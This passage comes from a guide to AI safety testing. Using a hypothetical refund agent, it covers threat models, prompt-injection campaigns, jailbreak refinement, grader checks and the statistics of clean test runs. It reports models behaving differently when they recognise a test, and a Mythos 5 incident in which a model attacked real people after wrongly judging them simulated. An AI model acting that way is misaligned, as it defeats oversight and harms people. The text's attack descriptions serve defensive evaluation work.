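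A stopping rule prevents both problems if the retailer writes it down before testing and counts every test. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, has a strict version that would work well here. Auditors register the budgets, validity rules and stopping procedure before the run, and every confirmatory audit they start uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if they never finish it.

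Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, adds the expected results and the deviations the evaluators will allow. In *STREAM* (2025), a reporting standard that so far concentrates on chemical and biological risks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues ask what result would have falsified the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered it in advance.

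Few people state the claim and the attacker before testing. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, pre-registration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The researchers identified 29 choices in their analysis that they could settle beforehand, and found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

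The retailer only needs to register the goal, the resources and the scoring. It can leave the choice of attacks entirely open, which addresses the reasonable worry that registration would keep adaptive attackers from doing things nobody planned. Testers should also be free to look for harms outside the claim, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and the retailer can report those findings separately.

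### The refund agent's claim in full

The version numbers and limits here are invented, and whether one in ten is low enough is a separate decision.

> This claim covers the refund agent that reads the retailer's customer inbox (model version 4.2, filter version 7, payment software release 31) from 1 March to 31 August 2027. At most one in ten campaigns by the attacker described below will lead the agent to pay out more than 200 pounds in total on one order without genuine staff approval. The filter will hold back at most one in 100 genuine complaints. The claim lapses early if anyone changes the model, its instructions, the filter or the payment software.

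| Part of the threat model | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Aim | To get more than 200 pounds on one order |
| Skill | Can program and has read published research on prompt injection |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Knows that all three exist, but has not seen the code or the filter's settings |
| Access | Can send emails and read replies; has no staff login |
| Accounts | Up to five, each with a real order |
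| Time | 20 hours of work within two weeks |
| Money | 500 pounds, including the orders |
| Tolerance of being caught | Accepts losing all five accounts |

The words "in total on one order" cover repeated small refunds, which the payment software does not yet stop. The retailer should make the software add up refunds on each order before paying anyone to attack the agent.

The record also sets out how to score a campaign by the furthest stage it reaches: the filter holds the email, the agent declines, the payment software rejects the request, or the money leaves. Only the last outcome counts against the claim. If the payment software rejects the request, the claim stands, but the retailer can no longer cite the filter and the training as protection against that kind of email.

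The retailer commits to 30 campaigns and counts every one that starts. The attack test supports the claim only if none succeeds, because even one success in 30 would leave a real chance that the true rate is above one in ten. A separate sample of genuine complaints tests the limit on wrongful blocking. The retailer also names its testers and agrees in advance that they can stand in for the attacker, so it cannot call them unrealistically good afterwards.

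### A vague version of the same claim

Suppose the retailer had instead written, "Our refund agent has several layers of protection and is robust against realistic attacks." The table shows how the test results affect each version of the claim.

| Result | Reply that the vague version allows | Verdict under the full claim |
|---|---|---|
| A tester gets 900 pounds after 15 hours | Real thieves are not that skilled | The test does not support the claim |
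| A tester gets five refunds of 200 pounds on one order | Each payment was within the limit | The test does not support the claim |
| The agent requests 900 pounds and the software rejects it | The layers worked | The claim stands, with a recorded failure of the filter and the training |
| The filter holds back a tenth of genuine complaints | Security has a price | The claim fails its second limit |
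| An attack succeeds after a model update | It worked when the retailer tested it | The claim has lapsed, and the retailer has none for the new model |

The full claim also excludes some attacks, such as one that takes 60 hours, one in which an employee forges an approval, or one in which a customer lies about a broken kettle to get 150 pounds. The retailer may need separate claims for the last two. These exclusions are in writing before the first test, so an insurer who thinks them too generous can object while they can still be changed. The limit of five accounts is the most questionable, since a thief may need only another email address and a cheap order to open a sixth.

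## Designing and running the tests

The retailer has a written claim, a description of the thief and a commitment to run 30 campaigns. It still has to decide who plays the thief, what those people may see, and which copy of the agent they attack. If it makes any of these choices carelessly, the tests can end with no successful attacks for reasons that have little to do with the safeguards.

### Choosing the testers

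The retailer's own engineers are the cheapest testers. They already know how the payment software checks an approval, and they can repair a fault the day they find it. Business Standard similarly says in-house testing is growing at AI companies because a developer that finds a weakness during training can still change the safeguards before release. But engineers who built a filter tend to attack it in the ways they had in mind when they built it.

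Outsiders are more likely to try something that insiders would not. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system. In an unusual version of this, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025. The retailer has no rival to swap with, but it can hire security testers. It makes sense for insiders to find and fix the easy faults first, so that the outsiders spend their paid hours on the hard ones. Whether paid outsiders are independent enough is a separate question.

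Programs can try thousands of variations overnight, while people notice possibilities that nobody told the program to vary. Nasr and colleagues broke the same two prompt-injection defences both ways. The methods also work well together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers built a system that took a weak universal jailbreak and refined it into an effective one. (Anthropic gives no exact threshold for "universal".)

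Automated search optimizes for whatever the scoring rule rewards, so if an AI judge does the scoring, the search may find ways to fool the judge without getting past the safeguards. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), which uses an AI model to play a difficult customer, avoids this problem by testing only on tasks where a program can check the final state of the environment. The refund agent also suits automated search because a program can check how much money left the account.

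### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing versions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking such sets across model generations to see whether a known problem has come back. But a fixed set is poor evidence of how the agent would handle a thief who reads its replies and tries again.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests in which Cisco's researchers attacked 15 flagship models of the time, first with single prompts and then in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude models resisted single prompts best, but attackers who could adapt still succeeded 11 to 16% of the time.

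Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of any model in conversation, at about 8%. Cisco concludes that the two kinds of test rank the models differently, so a buyer can't estimate a model's risk in conversation by adding a safety margin to its single-prompt score.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) starts from the premise that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company arguing against single-prompt tests because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and Anthropic fails the tested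 model on the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate.

That rule is stricter for longer conversations, because each extra reply is another chance to fail. Anyone who reports a failure rate for conversations should therefore report how long they were.

Anthropic also objects to using refusal rates to measure safety. As Ryan recounts, a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well but leave a person in crisis without help. The company recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

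### Single safeguards and the whole system

Suppose the filter alone misses 10% of attack emails and the model alone obeys 10%. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If they fail on the same emails, 10% get past both, and if they never fail on the same email, none do. Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, so only a test of the whole system measures the rate in the claim.

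In a whole-system test, a payment limit could hide the fact that a filter is useless. Testers can address this by testing the complete system, then repeating a smaller test with each safeguard switched off in turn. This takes more work than it sounds, because results for whole systems are noisier. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher interviewed by NPR, says that each step from testing a model to testing a whole system adds sources of variance.

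The complete system is the one customers use, with the same settings. In Cisco's study, switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks roughly in half, a change of more than 40 percentage points. Help Net Security reports that the researchers found no public benchmark or model card showing this kind of variation. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers studying chatbots' effects on users, warns against testing through an API when the claim is about the consumer product.

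### What the testers should know, and how long they should have

Unlike testers, real thieves can wait for months and compare notes with one another. The easiest way to make up the difference is to give testers the filter's design, so that they needn't spend a week working out what it does. It also means that the claim doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. If well-informed testers fail, thieves with the same skill and hours but less information would probably fail too. Failure by uninformed testers is only weak evidence that a thief who has talked to a former employee would fail.

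Anthropic has described what it learned from giving this kind of access to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Both organizations tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters for spotting jailbreaks, before and after release. Anthropic gave them early prototypes, models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, details of the safeguards' architecture, and a list of known vulnerabilities. It also let them see the classifiers' scores, which can show whether a change to an attack brought it closer to succeeding even when the attack is still blocked.

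Anthropic concluded that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, and that sustained work uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation could. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the individual fault. Anthropic does not report a comparison with an equally skilled team that lacked the scores and documents, so we can't tell how much the access helped. Still, the testers found faults in a system that its developer had already worked hard on.

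The main objection to letting testers see everything is that it is unrealistic. Wang and colleagues want red teams to concentrate on what real attackers might do, and someone seeking a fraudulent refund will never see the filter's scores. The retailer can address this by testing in two stages. In the first, testers see everything and look for faults. In the second, they keep what they have learned but can only send emails and read replies, as a real attacker would.

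The claim sets a minimum budget of 20 hours per campaign. To judge whether that gave testers enough time to show what they could do, the retailer can log when they found each weakness. More hours would probably add little if testers found four weaknesses in the first week and none in the next two, but if they found the fourth on the last afternoon, there is probably at least one more. Paying testers a bonus for every bypass also helps, because it gives them more reason to keep trying at hour 18.

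### Agents that use tools

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot: a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. A test that asked Copilot harmful questions and graded its answers would have missed this flaw, because exploiting it didn't require a harmful question.

To test for such flaws, the tester gives the agent an ordinary task with several steps. The refund agent has to read a complaint, look up the order, decide on a refund and send the request. The tester runs this task with and without text planted in one of the places the agent reads, such as the email, an attachment or a note on the order. The attack worked if the agent overpays only with the planted text, but if it overpays both times, the retailer has found an ordinary error. The tester should also record whether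 the agent finished the customer's task.

Scoring has to cover what the agent does as well as what it writes. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models which handle both text and images became less safe when they worked through tools, although some differences between the two test settings were unavoidable. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) scores the written part of a reply separately from the tool call, and counts a reply with only a tool call as containing no refusal. An evaluator using a single combined score could easily pass a refund agent that writes "I'm sorry, I can't approve this" and requests 900 pounds anyway.

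Qi and colleagues recommend looking at intermediate steps too, which the retailer does with its scale of how far each attack got. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that agents change the state of their surroundings as they work, so the retailer has to reset every order and account between campaigns. Otherwise a refund from the third campaign will affect the fourth.

### Positive controls

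Thirty clean campaigns could mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the testers were poor, the test mailbox dropped half the emails, or the scoring program failed to record refunds. A positive control helps to separate these explanations. The retailer makes a copy of the agent with a fault that it knows a thief could use, and testers attack the copy under the same rules, with the same hours and scoring. If they get no money out of that copy either, the retailer can't use their failure against the real agent as evidence.

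The retailer needs copies with easy faults and copies with hard ones. Almost anyone could break a copy with every safeguard switched off, so breaking it shows only that the mailbox and the scoring work. A fault that takes a skilled person ten hours to find tests the testers' skill. The testers shouldn't know which copy they are attacking, or they will try harder on the one they know has a fault. The range of models that Anthropic gave the government institutes could serve as a set of controls, though Anthropic supplied it mainly to help testers develop attacks and score the results.

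Controls are harder to build for claims about a model's own conduct. One approach is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and ask auditors to find it. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, argues that neither these games nor current capability tests strongly support the claim that an assessment would catch a misaligned model. Anthropic relied on such a claim when it concluded, with moderate confidence, that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training. The refund agent's controls have the same limitation, which affects how much the retailer can rely on them when it calculates what its results prove.

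### Checking the graders

According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that AI judges may favour longer answers or models from their own developer, and may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning. Anthropic therefore advises evaluators to compare the judge's ratings with those of human experts and report the level of agreement, to consider using a judge model that is not one of those being tested, and to read some transcripts themselves.

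A single figure for how often an AI judge agrees with people can be misleading. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* compared its AI judge with people on 100 responses and found 97% agreement. If people had called only three of those responses harmful, a judge that called all 100 harmless would also have scored 97%. The evaluator should report agreement separately for the responses that people called harmful and the ones they called harmless.

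Some evaluators correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, the main judge, GPT-4o, agreed with a Claude model on 92% of a validation sample. If both judges called about 78% of outputs harmful, as GPT-4o did, they would agree about 66% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, would be 0.77. That is good agreement, though weaker than 92% suggests. Agreement between AI judges also can't replace the comparison with people, because the judges may all miss the same harmful answer.

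### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test. Monitoring after release may not make up for this, because UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from the institute's pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Anthropic has measured how often recognising a test affects what its Claude Mythos 5.2 model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared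 with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. A transcript can score lower even if the model recognised the test, as long as the judge found no link between that recognition and the model's actions.

Suppose a developer audits 100 transcripts and finds no misconduct. At Anthropic's rate, recognition of the test shaped a choice in 43 of them. The other 57 are better evidence, but the model may have recognised the test in some of those too, so they don't establish how it behaves when it thinks the consequences are real. They also aren't a random sample, and may come from the scenarios that were easiest to make realistic. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report the direction or size of recognition's effect on the model's behaviour, so readers can't correct for it.

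Models can behave worse when they suspect a test. In one OpenAI study, models that did a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't measure the rates accurately.

When Anthropic re-created an incident involving its Mythos 5 model, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers count such failures. It investigates a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026 during which Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. In the incident and in later re-creations, the model reasoned, without valid justification,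 that its targets were simulated. A rule that excused any failure in which the model mentions a simulation would therefore have excused the attempted attack on real people.

Failures therefore deserve more weight than clean results here. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reached a similar view when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It thought recognition of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, and noted some minor misconduct that the assessment had missed. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic admits models may recognise tests more often than its methods detect.

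A developer can at least measure how recognizing a test affects the model's conduct by running the same scenario with and without the details that reveal it is a test, and reporting both rates. OpenAI replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, for a similar reason, although inconsistent replies from simulated tools can still reveal the test. A developer that hasn't made such a measurement should state that its claims about the model's conduct describe conduct during tests.

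### Signs of a weak test

Someone who sees only the final report can still look for these signs:

- The attacks came from public lists. The supplier may have trained the model or tuned the filter on the same lists, in which case a good score may reflect familiarity.
- Testing stopped at the first clean run. The report should give the dates and results of all the earlier runs and say what changed between them.
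- The tested version differs from the deployed one, or the report doesn't give version numbers and settings.
- Nobody compared the automatic grader with people, or the report gives one overall agreement figure and no breakdown.
- The testers never broke anything. Without a positive control, the reader has to take their ability on trust.

### A test plan for the refund agent

The plan has an open stage for finding faults and a counted stage for testing the claim. The numbers are invented, like the ones in the claim.

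| Part of the plan | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Open stage | Two outside testers work with the retailer's engineers for two weeks. They see the payment code and the filter's scores, attack copies with each safeguard switched off in turn, and use automated search to develop whatever they find |
| Repairs | The engineers fix the faults, and the retailer puts the new version numbers into the claim before the counted stage begins |
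| Counted stage | Twelve other outside testers run three campaigns each, 36 in all, within the claim's limits on time, money and accounts. They have the findings of the open stage but no staff login |
| Positive controls | Six of the 36 campaigns, chosen at random, use weakened copies: three with an easy fault and three with a hard one. The other 30 count towards the claim |
| Scoring | A program checks the dummy payment accounts and records the furthest stage each attack reached. Two people check its records against the logs |
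| Ordinary mail | The filter processes 1,000 genuine past complaints that its developers have not used, and staff check every email it holds back |

The retailer decides in advance that testers must break all three easy controls and at least two of the hard ones. If they don't, it discards any of the other 30 campaigns that ended without a theft but keeps any that succeeded, because a theft is informative however poor the testers were. After each campaign, it tells the tester which copy of the agent they attacked, so that nobody uses the next campaign to pursue a fault that the real agent doesn't have.

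The retailer makes the test harder to recognise by mixing the attack emails with ordinary complaints, with the names changed, and having the usual staff handle requests for approval. Because it rents the model, the retailer can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it can search the agent's written output for remarks about being in a test and report how often they occur. It also resends some of the attacks in an obviously artificial setting to see whether the results change.

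The copies can reach only dummy accounts and have no internet access. A refund agent with its safeguards switched off should not have access to real money. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped many of its evaluations with internet access after its own incidents.

The 36 campaigns take 720 hours and cost 57,600 pounds at 80 pounds an hour. A retailer that can't afford this could make a weaker claim. Imitating a thief who gives up after five hours would cost 14,400 pounds, but the retailer would then have to state the five-hour limit in its claim.

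## What a test result proves

Suppose the retailer runs its 30 counted campaigns and no tester gets more than 200 pounds out of the agent on one order. A test with no observed failures gives a null result. The agent's true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were one campaign in fifty, 30 campaigns would produce no failures 55% of the time.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The retailer's positive controls check thoroughness, and arithmetic mostly determines what the number of trials can establish.

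### The bound after a clean run

If each trial has the same chance p of ending in a failure, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials. When n is above about 30, the result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

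The bound for the retailer's 30 campaigns is 9.5%, just under the 10% that the claim allows. If one of the campaigns had ended in theft, the bound would be about 15%.

The same equation, solved for n, gives the size of test to plan:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A limit of one in ten needs 29 clean campaigns. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. They accept 90% because a pilot study only has to show whether a larger trial is worthwhile. The retailer could also accept 90%, which would take 22 campaigns and save 12,800 pounds, but it would have to state the lower confidence level in its claim.

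A test with more trials gives a tighter bound. Kaur calculates the bound for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. If the retailer sent the agent 520 attack emails and none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.57%. A thief with a script can send 10,000 emails of the kind tested, and the result would not rule out 57 of them succeeding.

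The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound, because that also depends on how likely the rate was to be above the bound before the test.

A test can also give an upper bound on the failure rate when some failures occur, although the formula is longer. The retailer claims that the filter will hold back at most one genuine complaint in 100, and the test uses 1,000 genuine complaints. The result would support that limit at 95% confidence if the filter held back four of them, but not if it held back five, even though five in 1,000 is only half the permitted rate.

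### How far a clean run should shift the odds

An upper bound doesn't tell the retailer how much more confident it should be than before the test. For that, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, the same fraction from Bayes' rule that determined how much a clean record could say about hidden objectives. For a clean run it is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Here q1 is the chance that one trial produces a failure if the system is unacceptably risky, and q0 is that chance if it is acceptable. A ratio near zero is strong evidence that the system is acceptable, and a ratio of one is no evidence.

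Suppose an unacceptable refund agent loses money in 10% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 5%. Thirty campaigns without a loss then give a likelihood ratio of about 0.20, so the odds that the agent is unacceptable fall by a factor of about five. If the unacceptable agent loses money in 20% of campaigns and the acceptable one in 2%, the same 30 campaigns cut the odds by a factor of about 440. Anyone who reports a likelihood ratio therefore has to report the two rates as well.

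Kaur mostly compares a failure rate with half that rate, because safety reports commonly claim a 50% improvement. The last three rows of the table use that comparison.

| True failure rate of the riskier system | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 520 trials all come out clean | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| Clean trials needed to put the 95% bound below this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
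| Clean trials needed to halve the odds of the riskier system | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Clean trials needed to cut those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Clean trials needed to cut them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A system that fails 1% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 520 trials, so a clean run is good evidence against a problem that common. A system that fails 0.01% of the time would pass the same test about 95% of the time, so a clean run is almost no evidence against a problem that rare. Detecting a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Kaur calculates that with a ceiling of 100,000 trials, a clean run can't halve the odds if the riskier system fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000.

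Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, such as the code that enforces the retailer's payment limit.

The size of the shift to require depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's derivation, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1 / (L × O), where O is the odds before the test that the system is unacceptable, and L is the loss from deploying an unacceptable system divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a bad deployment 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs the hundredfold shift in the table's last row. From the same odds, the retailer's fivefold shift would justify deployment only if a bad deployment were at most five times as bad as a needless delay.

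Whether one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean run depends on the failure rates being compared. If a system's failure rate is either 0.01% or 0.005%, a clean run of 520 trials lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while a single failure nearly doubles them. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the clean run is the stronger evidence and cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. In that case, even a single failure in 520 trials favours the lower rate, because a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average.

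That only applies to claims about rates. One reproducible failure disproves the retailer's original claim that "no email" could make the agent overpay.

### Why a high attack success rate can be uninformative

The likelihood ratio depends on the gap between q1 and q0 as well as on the number of trials. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures, in which a team of testers breaks 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unacceptable fall ninefold. A system would have to pass about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list to get the same reduction, if unacceptable systems failed 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones failed 0.05%. This is the best statistical argument for paying skilled people instead of buying a longer list of attacks.

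Suppose another team breaks 90% of unacceptable systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by this team cuts the odds by only a third, and even five in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is one no matter how many campaigns the team runs.

Testers with a staff login could probably get 900 pounds out of any refund agent, because they could approve the payment themselves. Their attack success rate would be high, but about the same for a well-protected agent as for a badly protected one. If an attack failed, the most likely reason would be a mistake by the tester.

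The retailer can estimate q1 only roughly from its positive controls. If testers break two of the three copies with a hard fault, the best estimate is 67%, but the 95% lower bound is about 14%. Three copies are enough to identify very poor testers, but too few to give a reliable value for the formula. Kaur adds that if the real system behaves better when it recognises a test, a rate measured on the control will be too high, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

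The rate for an acceptable system is harder to estimate, as Kaur acknowledges, because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable. The retailer can partly avoid this problem by defining an acceptable agent as one that loses money in at most 2% of campaigns, which makes q0 at most 2%. A developer testing for hidden objectives cannot do this, because nobody can supply a model that certainly lacks them. If only an upper limit on q0 is available, using it in the formula gives a cautious answer.

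### What counts as one trial

All these formulas are valid only if n counts independent trials, where the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of another. Test prompts often aren't independent because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. If the filter stops one email, it will probably stop nine rewordings of it, so the nine add less information than nine unrelated emails would.

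Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the average number of prompts in a family, and r measures how closely outcomes within a family agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical outcomes. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If the 520 attack emails consist of 52 templates with ten variations each, and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The emails then provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. If all ten variations always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 52 trials, with a bound of 5.6%. Kaur treats substituting the effective number of emails for the actual number as an approximation and prefers a model that represents the clustering directly. A clean run provides no information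 about r, because every outcome is the same, so the retailer would have to estimate r from a run that had some failures, for example on a weakened copy of the agent.

In published results, the bound can depend heavily on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanies the model's release, reports a test of prompt injection against a browser agent with the company's strongest safeguards on. The test made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.23% per attempt. If the ten attempts in a scenario always succeed or fail together, the test had only 129 independent trials, and the bound is 2.3%. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two.

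An adaptive campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains. If the retailer's testers run 30 clean campaigns of 100 emails each, they have 30 clean trials, and it would be wrong to count every email and report 3,000 trials with a bound of 0.1%. Kaur considers this miscounting the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formulas in its own favour. A second independent trial requires a different tester to start again with nothing carried over from the first.

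By that standard, the retailer's test plan has a flaw. Twelve testers run the 30 counted campaigns, about two and a half each, and a tester who overlooks something in one campaign may well overlook it in the next. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1.3, so the 30 campaigns provide as much evidence as about 23 independent ones, and the bound is 12%, which is above the limit in the claim. In the worst case, where each tester's campaigns always end the same way, the 30 campaigns count as only 12 trials and the bound is 22%.

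The remedy is to hire a different tester for each of the 36 campaigns, including the six on weakened copies. The testing takes the same number of hours, though finding 36 qualified people is more work. The testers would still share the briefing from the open stage, so anything the briefing overlooks could affect all of them.

A model that recognises tests creates a similar problem. If it detects a test at the start and behaves well from then on, all of its answers depend on that one detection, so extra prompts add much less information than they would if the answers were independent.

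### Repeated attempts

Real attackers don't stop after one try. The calculation for a thief with several accounts works for any number k of independent attempts, each with a chance p of success:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at an attack independently has a 1% chance of working, the attack has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. But a measured rate of 1% can also mean that the attack always works on one target in a hundred and never works on the others. In that case, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target is still only 1%.

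Anthropic reports that in a test of Opus 5 on coding tasks without extra safeguards, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded with the model's extended thinking switched on. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in 67% of scenarios, or about 27. It succeeded in 13. In a similar test where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the same calculation predicts at least one success in about nine of 14 scenarios, but all the successes came from one scenario.

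The average success rate overstated the vulnerability of most scenarios and greatly understated it in one, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. For an operator whose product resembles that scenario, the 7.5% is more relevant than the average.

Extrapolating from each request separately causes the opposite error. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict how many would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The simple method calculates each request's chance of success in 1,000 attempts from its observed success rate. Its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, because a request that failed 100 times gets an estimated rate of zero and is therefore predicted never to succeed.

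Feng and colleagues instead fit a curve, the beta distribution, to the spread of success rates across requests. This leads to a rule for larger numbers of attempts:

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n / N)^a

The exponent a, which comes from the fitted curve, determines how quickly the share of unbroken requests falls as attempts increase. If half the requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. The method's predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average.

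One study found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, one method did worse than a rival on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the rival. Testers who made only one attempt per request would have picked the wrong method as the main threat. The models in the study are now old. The attempts were also independent, so the results don't describe an attacker who learns from refusals.

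The retailer avoids most of this by treating the whole campaign as one trial, so the result already accounts for whatever a thief can learn or repeat in 20 hours. It still has to consider how many thieves there will be. If ten thieves each run such a campaign with a 10% chance of success, the most the claim allows, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets paid.

### When two success rates can be compared

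Companies often cite attack success rates to claim that a new version is safer than the old one or than a competitor's product. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such a comparison. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the measurements must be accurate enough to estimate them. They liken violating the first condition to running a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

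In jailbreak studies, the attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, such as getting an answer to a particular harmful request, so it rises with the number of attempts allowed per goal. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave an older Meta model, Llama 2, 160 requests without any attack technique and sampled 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60%. A high score after many attempts may therefore be due mostly to repetition rather than to the attack technique.

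The second condition fails when the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reversed which model looked safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

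In a more recent example, Anthropic published two different scores for Opus 5 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In July 2026, the company reported that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives 4.8%. The increase doesn't show that Opus 5 became less safe, because the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Anthropic had also begun running it with filters that pass some requests to an older model, so that model may account for part of the new score.

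The comparison within the September document is better because Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 faced the same attacks with the same arrangement of filters. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, which is decent evidence that it resists these attacks better than Opus 5. Anthropic also left out models that were targeted in the competitions that produced the attacks, since people had tailored the attacks to those models.

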